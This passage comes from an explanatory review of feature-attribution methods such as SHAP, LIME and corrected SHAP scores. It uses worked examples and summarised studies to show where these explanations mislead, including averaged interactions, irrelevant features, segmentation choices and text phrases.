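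SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. LIME, gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets but failed in many other cases. On images, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often fairly simple, which would make a local slope a better guide.

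The version of LIME tested fitted a penalised linear model to 100 copies of the input with small random changes to the feature values. It had no bins or on/off components, which made it closer to a smoothed gradient than to the usual LIME software. So the good results on tabular data may not carry over to the software's default settings.

The recourse task also put SHAP at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to complexity. Its rule compared the attribution directly with a threshold, which is the natural way to read an attribution but fails even for linear models. If a linear model's features are spread symmetrically around their averages, the sign of a SHAP value matches the sign of the weight only about half the time. Dividing the SHAP value by the feature's difference from its average would recover the weight exactly. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients did better with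 each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value lies below the minimum and the sign can't flip for that reason. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against reading the numbers directly, but weaker evidence that the numbers contain no usable information.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can test a change directly. Running it once with fever set to 0 gives the sickness score without the fever, which is 5. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and evaluating the model repeatedly at relevant inputs. To find spurious features, they sample random values of a feature near its actual value and check whether the output changes.

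This procedure provably never flags a feature that has no effect, and its sensitivity approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. The proof assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. Without such a limit, a model could have a narrow spike that every sample misses.

The number of model runs needed depends on the question, and it rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, because the samples have to cover their combinations. In one example, a watermark occupies ten pixels of an image, and the user wants to know whether changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Detecting such a change with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs, even if the output can change no faster than the input.

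Querying the model directly also requires the user to know which changes to test. When the model has hundreds of features, an attribution may still be a reasonable way to decide which changes to try first, as long as the user then tries them.

### Interaction values

Another option is to report more than one number per feature, as some extensions of SHAP do by dividing each attribution into a main effect and interactions with other features. The interaction between two features measures how much the effect of one changes when the other is present. In the sickness example, fever adds 5 without a cough and subtracts 3 with one, so the interaction is −3 − 5 = −8.

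SHAP's interaction values split the −8 interaction equally, assigning −4 to each symptom. Since each symptom's attribution is +1, its main effect must be +5. The explanation now consists of +5 for fever, +5 for cough and −8 for having both, which add up to 2. A reader can now work out that removing the fever removes both its +5 and the −8, so the score rises by 3.

With more than two features, interactions between pairs recover only part of what averaging hides, because each interaction is also an average over the presence or absence of the remaining features. In the earlier example of a model that returns 1 only when all three symptoms are present, each symptom has an attribution of 1/3 and each pair has an interaction of 1/2. Each symptom receives half of each of its two interactions, which leaves a main effect of 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6. This negative main effect could easily mislead someone,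 since no symptom ever lowers the model's score. Removing one symptom removes its main effect and both its interactions, so the predicted drop in the score is −1/6 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5/6, but the actual drop is 1.

The list also grows quickly with the number of features. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and a full account of their interactions has one term for every coalition.

### When an explanation is informative

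For some models, attributions do show how changing a feature changes the score. If a model is additive, meaning it is a sum of single-feature functions, a feature's marginal SHAP value is the value of its function minus that function's average. Changing the feature then changes the score by exactly the change in its SHAP value. But one attribution gives only one point on that function, so a reader may still know nothing about the neighbouring points.

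*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes the role of such background knowledge precise. The user starts with a class of functions that could be the model, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The prediction lets the user rule out every function that gives this input a different score, and the explanation lets them rule out every function that would receive a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, there is a positive probability that it rules out a set of scores the prediction had left possible.

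An explanation can exclude some functions without revealing anything about the model's predictions. For example, a decision tree's score is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at an input excludes trees that split exactly there, but a tree that splits slightly to one side can give the same scores on any sample.

Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth but uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values depend on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A tree of unlimited depth can put each sampled input in a leaf so small that it contains no such inputs, so the sample can have any scores without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. Once the sample and the explained input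 occupy all of them, no leaves are left to adjust to match the SHAP values.

Explanations are also uninformative for additive models if the function for each feature can be a tree of unlimited depth. In such a model, SHAP correctly gives the contribution of an age of 43, but an age of 43.1 could have a completely different one. Any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for these classes of models, which is a problem for people who hope to understand a whole model by collecting SHAP values.

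This result is broader than the impossibility theorem because it also covers gradients and counterfactual explanations. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the gradient can change only at a limited rate. A counterfactual explanation is an input that the model puts in a different class. If it is the nearest such input, the explanation is informative even for very complex models, because every closer input must have the original class. In practice, search programs usually find a close input without a guarantee that it's the nearest.

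An explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region, so this test is easy to pass. An uninformative explanation rules out no predictions with certainty, but it might still make some more probable than others, a possibility Günther and colleagues leave for future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, but they object to relying on them in high-stakes decisions, where a patient or applicant needs conclusions that hold.

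### Explanation cards

The model's provider often has to supply the information that makes an explanation usable. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for this information. An explanation card contains the explanation, the results of additional checks on the model, and instructions about which conclusions a reader can draw.

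In one SHAP example, a doctor uses a model to predict chronic heart disease. A patient aged 43 has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor may assume stability, meaning that similar patients of a similar age have similar values. This was false for one model, a random forest. Among the 50 patients most similar to the patient whose prediction was being explained, some of nearly the same age had positive values and others had negative ones.

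A dependence plot, which shows many patients' SHAP values against their ages, reveals this kind of instability, but the doctor can misread it in two other ways. The doctor might notice that a 53-year-old has a value of zero and conclude that the 43-year-old's predicted risk would be higher ten years later. Günther and colleagues call this extrapolation. The doctor might also see the values rise across the plot and conclude that predicted risk rises with age, which they call monotonicity. In a model of 100 shallow trees, the plot rose with age around one patient, but the prediction fell when Günther and colleagues increased only that patient's age.

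The plot is misleading because changing age can also change the SHAP values of the other features. In the sickness score example, fever and cough each get +1 for a patient with both symptoms. If the fever disappears, fever's attribution drops to 0 and cough's rises to +5. Someone who looks only at fever's attributions would expect the score to fall by 1, but it rises by 3.

In an additive model, changing age leaves the other attributions the same, so the plot shows the effect of age exactly. Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for a limited region. If each SHAP value in that region depends almost entirely on its own feature, with a remaining variance of at most ε, an additive model can approximate the original there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features, the bound is 100ε, so it is useful only if the remaining variances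 are very small.

The SHAP card starts with the patient's score and a region defined by the 50 most similar patients. It then plots those patients' SHAP values for each feature, with a fitted line. To check whether the plot for age reflects the model's behaviour, the program varies each of the 50 patients' ages across the region and runs the model again. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest resulting changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to the effect of age. If they are far apart, the card carries a warning that the plot doesn't show how the prediction changes.

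This is a clear improvement over a bare SHAP value, but the dotted lines come from direct queries to the model and would be useful even without the SHAP values. They also cover only the 50 patients, not every possible combination of values in the region. That region can be large. In the published example, it includes men aged 29 to 62. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the cards reduce misinterpretation, and they acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical than their card for counterfactual explanations.

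### Features that are inactive for this input

An attribution can also include effects from a part of the model that isn't used for the input. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that returns x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ is positive. All the features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

Suppose x₆ is negative, so that x₃ has no effect on the score. If x₃ joins the coalition before x₆, half of the background cases still have a positive x₆, so x₃ adds half its value. If it joins after x₆, it adds nothing. SHAP averages the two cases, so x₃ gets a quarter of its value. By the same reasoning, x₁ gets three quarters of its value. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 0.8, the inactive x₃ gets 0.20 and the active x₁ gets 0.15, although small changes to x₃ would not change the score.

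Amoukou and Brunel tested how often the highest-ranked features, excluding the switch, were the active ones. They also used a model with curved pieces and one with products of features. Their own method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse predictions become when a feature is left out. It groups inputs for which the same features matter and averages the results within each group. LOCO, the global version, averages over all inputs.

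| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |

The 41% figure for SHAP is surprisingly low. In the linear case, exact SHAP values give active features three times as much weight as inactive ones, so ranking features by the size of their values should find about 80% of the active ones. The way the experiment estimated or ranked the values may have contributed to the poor result. The problem would remain with exact values, though, because they would still miss about a fifth of the active features.

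Whether credit for x₃ is a mistake depends on the question. The feature has no effect when this input changes slightly, but it matters once x₆ becomes positive, and SHAP's comparison with the background includes such cases. R-LOCO is better suited to finding active features, but it measures an increase in error, so it doesn't show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score.

### Mistaking the model for the world

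A model's inputs are only records of things in the world, so knowing how the model would respond to a changed input doesn't establish what would happen if the thing itself changed. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* examined how often business researchers overlook this. It searched more than 700 papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used them to explain a model. In 42% of these, the researchers drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. Some inferred that a feature had a positive or negative effect on the outcome, some compared the importance of features, and some named the most influential ones. One paper used SHAP to identify what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

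Such conclusions require both that the model has captured the relationships in the data and that the explanation describes the model in the relevant way. The study tested them on simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features, so the true effects were known. It trained black-box models on the data and compared SHAP and LIME values with those effects. The values usually did not match the effects, often even in sign, and the agreement got worse as the number of features grew. This happened even with independent features and accurate models.

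For SHAP, this is again partly because a feature's attribution depends on whether its value is above or below average. Dividing the attribution by the value's distance from the average improved the agreement, as did averaging explanations over several accurate models, but neither removed the problem. The paper recommends using explanations to propose hypotheses about the data and testing them by other means.

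A model can rely on a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome. Such features are called suppressor variables, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP and LIME, among other methods, give them importance. Suppose a blood test measures a sign of disease plus an error caused by the room's temperature, and a second sensor measures that error separately. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second reading gets a non-zero attribution whenever it differs from its average. This correctly describes the model, but a doctor would be wrong to take the second reading for a risk factor, because it reflects only the room's temperature.

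## Contribution and logical relevance

Suppose a lender's model approves an application only if the applicant has a high income and no past default. It refuses an applicant who has a high income and a past default. The default alone is enough for refusal, whatever the applicant's income. Yet if all four combinations of income and default are equally common, SHAP gives income an attribution of +0.125. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that mismatches like this make Shapley values unsuitable for explaining predictions.

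### Sufficient reasons

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if the model makes that prediction for every input with the same values for those features. A sufficient reason, also known as an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. For the refused applicant, the default is the only sufficient reason, so income is irrelevant.

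A prediction can have several sufficient reasons. If a model refuses any applicant with a low income or a past default, an applicant with both has two sufficient reasons for refusal. Both features are relevant, and both would have to change for approval. In general, the relevant features are also exactly those that appear in the minimal sets of changes that alter the prediction, so an irrelevant feature never has to change for the prediction to change.

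### The argument against Shapley values

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure of importance should give zero to irrelevant features and a non-zero value to relevant ones.
2. For some models and inputs, exact Shapley values do not.
3. Shapley values can therefore mislead people about which features matter.

The second premise is a true mathematical claim. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for every number of features from four up, there is a yes/no function for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value, even when the values are computed exactly, without sampling error.

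Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, give three reasons for the first premise. Simpler explanations are preferable to ones with superfluous parts. If superfluous parts were allowed, a list of all the features would always count as an explanation. And an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction, as long as the features in a sufficient reason keep their values.

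### A counterexample with two features

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, it returns 2 when x₂ is 1 and −2 when x₂ is 0. We want to explain the model's output of 1 when both features are 1.

Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output, but fixing x₂ at 1 does not, because the output could still be 2. So x₁ is the only sufficient reason, and x₂ is irrelevant.

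| Features present | Possible outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 2, −2 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ is added first, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1. If it is added second, it lowers the average from 1.5 to 1. Its Shapley value is the mean of +0.5 and −0.5, which is 0. Adding x₂ first raises the average by 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. All the credit therefore goes to the irrelevant feature and none to the only relevant one. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP give the same values here.

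*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses an example of the same form, with outputs of 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 2 and −2. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous model with the same four averages as the table. The model's output can change only at a limited rate, so sudden jumps do not cause the problem.

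### Where the zero comes from

The zero for x₁ depends on the particular outputs 2 and −2. If we call them a and b, the Shapley value of x₁ is (4 − 3a − b)/8 and that of x₂ is (a − b)/8. Swapping the two outputs gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of −0.5. The sufficient reason stays the same because both outputs still differ from 1.

This is a serious problem if the numbers are only class labels, since averaging labels is meaningless. But analysts usually explain the probability that a classifier gives to a class. If 1, 2 and −2 are labels, the probability of class 1 is 1 when x₁ is 1 and 0 otherwise. The four coalition values, in the order of the table, are then 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, which matches their relevance.

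If the outputs are real quantities, such as profits in thousands of euros, the 0.5 attributed to x₂ is meaningful. In half of the background cases x₁ is 0, and changing x₂ then changes the output by 4. Someone who learns only that x₂ is 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 0.5 to 1.5. The attribution reflects this, although x₂ has no effect once x₁ is 1 and so resembles the inactive features in the previous section.

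The output would have been 2 if x₁ had been 0, so x₁ played a part even though it gets zero. A feature gets zero if it never changes the value function, but also if its effects cancel out.

### Evidence against the prediction

Labels can't explain the mismatch in the loan example, where the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The average output is 0.25 when no features are known, 0.5 if we know the income is high, and 0 if we know about the default. Income adds 0.25 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, for an average of +0.125. The same calculation gives −0.375 for the default.

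The positive number for income seems right, because a high income counts towards approval. For the same reason, a high income can't be part of a sufficient reason for refusal. If the model refuses everyone with a default and a high income, it also refuses everyone with a default and a low income, so the default alone is sufficient. The same applies to any feature value that can only push the output away from the actual prediction. Relevance leaves out evidence against the prediction, which a refused applicant may well want to know about.

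Several constructions in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* depend on this kind of evidence. In one example, a model returns 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. For an input of four ones, it returns 0. The first three features guarantee this output, so the fourth is irrelevant, but it gets the largest Shapley value, +0.17, while the others get −0.12 each. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that such a feature is never needed to keep or change the prediction. The fourth feature never has to change, but changing one of the first three changes the output to 1 only because the fourth is 1.

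In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), the same researchers respond to the objection that relevance and Shapley values may simply measure different things. They see no meaning for Shapley values that wouldn't mislead people if the decisive feature gets zero and a useless one gets the largest value. One possible answer is that the values measure a feature's average effect on the expected output, as the two-feature example shows. The researchers also argue that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. Their counterexamples do refute the claim that Shapley values track relevance, but Lundberg and Lee's three properties don't include that claim. The criticism applies better to people who describe the values as a feature's "influence" on a prediction without defining that word.

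### How often mismatches occur

For the *Inadequacy* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% |
| For the same input, a relevant feature has zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |

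Each function has 16 possible inputs and counts if the problem occurs for even one of them. The rates for individual inputs are much lower. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 105,184 of the 1,048,576 inputs, or about 10%.

This kind of misranking was often more common in models built from data. In six models with six to ten yes/no features, it affected between 3.1% and 59.4% of inputs, although no relevant feature received a score of exactly zero. In two decision trees from other publications, it affected 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%) for a tree that makes a medical diagnosis and 82 of 486 (16.9%) for one that judges whether fruit is ripe. In five decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin, it affected between 11.5% and 33.3% of the inputs tested.

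Misranking is therefore common in small models with discrete features. But these calculations treat all combinations of values as equally likely, which is unrealistic for symptoms that tend to occur together. The counts also combine cases where a feature is evidence against the prediction with cases where the ranking is harder to defend. They can't show how often misranking occurs in large neural networks, for which exact Shapley values are impractical to compute.

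### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues kept Shapley's rule for dividing credit but changed the value function. In one version, the value of a coalition is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only its features are fixed. This gives 0.5 and 0 in the two-feature example. They tested it on six small decision trees that had shown mismatches in earlier work. With the usual SHAP software, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, but this never happened with the new value function.

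But this version can still disagree with relevance. Suppose a model returns x₁ when x₃ is 0 and x₂ when x₃ is 1. For an input of three ones, the output is 1. The probability that the prediction stays the same is therefore the average output, so the new value function is identical to the old one. Both give 0.125 to x₁, 0.375 to x₂ and 0 to x₃. Yet x₃ is relevant, because x₂ and x₃ together form a sufficient reason.

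The group's main proposal, corrected SHAP scores, gives a coalition a value of 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. A feature's score is the share of joining orders in which its arrival makes the coalition sufficient. In the switch example, any coalition that contains x₂ and at least one other feature is sufficient. x₂ makes the coalition sufficient in four of the six orders, and x₁ and x₃ each do so in one, so the scores are 2/3 for x₂ and 1/6 each for x₁ and x₃. Political scientists use the same calculation, the Shapley–Shubik index, to measure voters' power. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

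The corrected scores lose some information, though. They are never negative, and for a classifier they always add up to 1. For the applicant with a high income and a default, the default gets 1 and income gets 0, so the scores don't show that the income helped. Scores based on sufficiency also ignore how many of the inputs that would change the prediction are ruled out by a coalition that isn't sufficient. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) raises this concern and proposes two further scores that measure how effectively each feature rules out such inputs.

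Corrected scores can also be harder to compute. Because a score of zero means that a feature is irrelevant, computing the scores exactly also determines whether each feature is relevant. Deciding relevance is NP-hard even for some kinds of model whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The program nuSHAP, described in *The Explanation Game* (2025), therefore estimates the scores by sampling joining orders.

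For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A coalition passes if every sampled input that shares its values has the same prediction. If the sample is the training data and no other patient shares any of a patient's values, each feature passes on its own, so all the features get the same score, as with exact matches in conditional SHAP.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, scoring the overlap between the top five features in each ranking from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small data set about iris flowers to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated. This is too strong for the iris data, but the rankings did have little in common on most of the larger data sets. However, low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better.

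### Relevance for numerical scores

The definition of a sufficient reason requires the prediction to stay the same. For a class, the meaning of "the same" is clear, but a probability may move from 0.90 to 0.91. Létoffé and colleagues therefore introduce a tolerance, δ, and treat two outputs as the same if they differ by at most δ. In the two-feature example, relevance depends on this tolerance:

| Tolerance δ | Sufficient reasons | Corrected score of x₁ | Corrected score of x₂ |
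|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below 3 | x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 or more | No feature needs fixing | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 1, an output of 2 counts as the same as 1, so fixing x₂ at 1 is now enough. This makes x₂, the earlier example of an irrelevant feature, exactly as important as the other feature. Like LIME's kernel width, the tolerance can change the explanation while the model stays the same.

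A tolerance of zero doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a model computes 10x₁ + 0.1x₂ from the same two features, and both are 1. Any change to either feature changes the output, so only fixing both is sufficient, and each gets a corrected score of 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.2, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. SHAP's values are 5 and 0.05, which correctly show that x₁ has a hundred times the effect of x₂.

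Relevance is a good standard for questions about a decision, such as whether a refusal would stand regardless of the applicant's income. It is less suitable when a patient wants to know why their predicted risk is 60% when the average is 20%, because the answer depends on how much each feature moved the score.

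## Superpixels, words and table columns as units of explanation

LIME, SHAP and the corrected SHAP scores can assign numbers only to parts of the input that someone has chosen in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this limit with a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". If the parts are superpixels, LIME can't explain this model, because the brownish tone belongs to the whole photo. Greying out one of thirty superpixels leaves the other 29 in sepia, so the photo still looks retro.

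With d components there are 2^d altered copies, and the explanation depends only on the model's scores for those copies. Two models that agree on all of them get the same explanation, even if they would treat a recoloured or rearranged image differently. For example, one classifier might recognise a red apple by its colour and another by its shape or the texture of its skin. Both scores drop sharply when grey covers the apple, so both explanations highlight the same patch. *LIMEcraft* (2021) criticises methods that cover parts of an image for measuring the importance of a location, but not of the colour, shape, position or brightness of what is there.

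Superpixel explanations lose counts in the same way. Suppose a photo shows three sheep, each in its own superpixel. One model returns 1 if at least two sheep are visible, another returns 1 only if all three are, and a third adds 1/3 for every visible sheep. SHAP gives each sheep 1/3 under all three models, because the sheep are interchangeable and the values have to add up to 1. Spatial relations are lost too. A model that looks for a cup on a table and a model that looks for a cup under a table both lose their score when grey covers either object.

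### The husky and the wolf

Readers often supply the missing property themselves, as an experiment in the original LIME paper shows. To create a classifier with a known fault, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. Its inputs came from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

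The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky in snow, which it called a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent, and the majority decided.

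| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is reasonable evidence that explanations help people notice such a fault, but the sample was small and no comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations. Almost half of the students had already suspected the snow, and a second look alone might have led some of the others to suspect it.

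The experiment is much weaker evidence that LIME can identify snow as the cause. LIME returned patches where covering the photo changed the score, and the students recognised snow in them. But the classifier might have responded to brightness, whiteness or a smooth texture. The researchers themselves mention a light background as an alternative to snow. Their scoring couldn't separate these possibilities either, because they counted "background" as a correct answer.

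Whether this classifier responds to snow or to brightness hardly matters for deciding whether to trust it, because a wolf detector that relies on the ground is a bad one either way. But someone who wants to predict its mistakes needs to know which, because a classifier that responds to brightness would also label a husky on pale sand as a wolf. The simplest way to find out is to run it on photos with pale sand, or to darken the snow in existing photos.

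### Where an image is cut and what covers the patches

The choice of superpixels also affects which locations stand out. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four ways of segmenting biological images and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly. Quick-Shift, the algorithm LIME commonly uses, agreed least with the areas a person had marked as relevant, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. Agreement with a person doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, because the model may have used something the person didn't mark. But the variation alone is a problem for anyone who sees only one of the four explanations.

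Segmentation can matter more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and attribution formula on 1,000 photographs and three networks. To score an explanation, they gradually covered the image twice, first starting with the pixels ranked least influential, then with those ranked most influential. The score is the network's average output in the first run minus that in the second, so a higher score means a better ranking.

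With one attribution per segment and the same smoothing at the edges, LIME's formula scored 15.0% on a regular grid and 17.4% on superpixels from an algorithm called SLIC. SHAP's formula scored 14.6% and 17.5%. Changing the segments therefore shifted the score by more than two points, while changing the formula shifted it by less than half a point. Sampling also affected the score. With 400 copies, SHAP's formula scored 22.3% when the copies were drawn at random but only 17.3% when they were chosen roughly as Kernel SHAP does by default. Pihlgren and Främling caution that nobody knows how well such scores reflect an explanation's usefulness to people.

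Scanned documents are a harder case because their meaning depends on both text and layout. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained the predictions of a network that sorts scans into 16 types, such as invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME with ordinary superpixels, a grid, and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text.

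| Components | Agreement between runs | R² of surrogate | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-Shift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Text boxes, with the rest of the page as one more component | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Agreement is the rank correlation between repeated runs. For the insertion score, the program starts from a masked page, restores the components in order of importance and averages the network's score along the way. Text boxes did well on all three measures, but their insertion score may be high because even a "masked" page still looks like a document. When text boxes are the only components, the program apparently never blacks out the paper around them. When the paper was made a component too (last row), the insertion score fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The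 grid's agreement is high partly because it has only 16 components, and a surrogate with few coefficients needs fewer copies.

Text boxes helped most clearly in finding a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that reveals their type, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which obscuring the codes substantially reduced classifiers' accuracy. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code made the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. A superpixel that contains a small code usually also contains some of the surrounding paper, which dilutes the code's effect.

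This comparison is one-sided because it uses only documents where the code had already ranked first with text boxes. Still, an analyst who used only superpixels would probably have missed the shortcut in most of them. Text boxes worked because this shortcut was text, and they would not help with a classifier that relied on margin width or scan darkness.

The colour used to fill covered patches also affects the prediction. In the earlier Eskimo dog example, the probability was still 77% when only one superpixel was visible and each of the others was filled with its average colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, repeated this with black, and the probability fell to 9%. The visible patch was therefore not enough on its own to produce the high probability. Average colours leave a coarse version of the dog visible, because neighbouring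 patches have slightly different colours and the edges between them follow the edges of the animal.

Sokol and Flach tested eight ways of colouring over segments to hide them, using 100 photos cut into between 5 and 40 segments. Filling each segment with its average colour removed the least information, especially when segments were smaller and more uniform. The five strong colours, pink and random colours all had similar effects. But a fixed colour is neutral only if the model doesn't associate it with any class, and a black patch may lower the score for reasons unrelated to what it covers. In the *LIMEtree* paper, Sokol and Flach also found that changing the fill to black changed LIME's explanation of a dog photo, even though they hid the same random combinations of segments.

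No simple colour rule seems to solve this. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried eight on a photo of a sticking plaster, including black, the patch's own average and the average of its neighbours. None led LIME to rank the plaster as the most important superpixel. Filling a patch with colour fails when the fill resembles the original patch, or when the patch's outline reveals what was there. The paper's own method, which fills the gap with realistic, computer-generated background, did find the plaster. An attribution from this method compares the plaster with the background generated in its place, so it depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

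### Words and phrases

Words have an advantage over image patches because a program can delete them outright and readers know what they mean. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier used the word itself as a shortcut, so the reader didn't have to guess which property of it mattered.

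Single words work less well when meaning depends on a phrase. Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores to parts of the phrase "not bad":

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

Suppose a model scores "not bad" at +1, "bad" alone at −2, and both "not" alone and an empty text at 0. "Not" adds 0 to the score if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so SHAP gives it the average, +1.5. "Bad" adds −2 or +1, so it gets −0.5. LIME with a very wide kernel gives the same values. If the model scores "good" alone at +2 and "not good" at −1, then "not" gets −1.5 and "good" gets +0.5. A person who saw only the first explanation might think the model treats "not" as a positive word. Neither explanation shows that "not" reverses the effect of the word after it.

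The original version of LIME also treats a text as a bag of words, so it keeps or removes all occurrences of a word together. In "not bad, but not good", it can't remove one "not" and keep the other. Sokol and Flach recommend including groups of neighbouring words as components, which preserves some of the dependence between them. If "not bad" is a single component, it gets the whole +1. Anchors, a later method from LIME's creators, gives rules instead of numbers. Knab and colleagues describe how these rules can link "not bad" to a positive review and "not good" to a negative one.

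SHAP can give a negative value to a phrase that reads as positive. *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) applied SHAP to different layers of a sentiment model and found negative values for "a fresh, quirky charm" at the first layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. At a later layer, a longer phrase containing those words had a strongly positive value, and the words after it, "to the formula", had a strongly negative one. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate such phrasing with criticism. This may be right, but the values also fit other explanations, such as the model responding to the sentence's length or structure.

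### Prompts of large language models

Since 2024, researchers have applied the same idea to large language models, with parts of the prompt as the components. These models return text instead of the score a classifier returns, so the method also has to turn each answer into a number.

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes TokenSHAP, which estimates how much each token in a prompt contributes to the model's answer. It runs the model on many versions of the prompt with different tokens missing and measures how similar each answer is to the answer to the full prompt. Similarity depends on which words the two answers share, with rarer words counting for more. A token gets a high attribution if the answers resemble the original more when it is present. But "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share most of their words, so a token that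 reverses the answer may get a low attribution.

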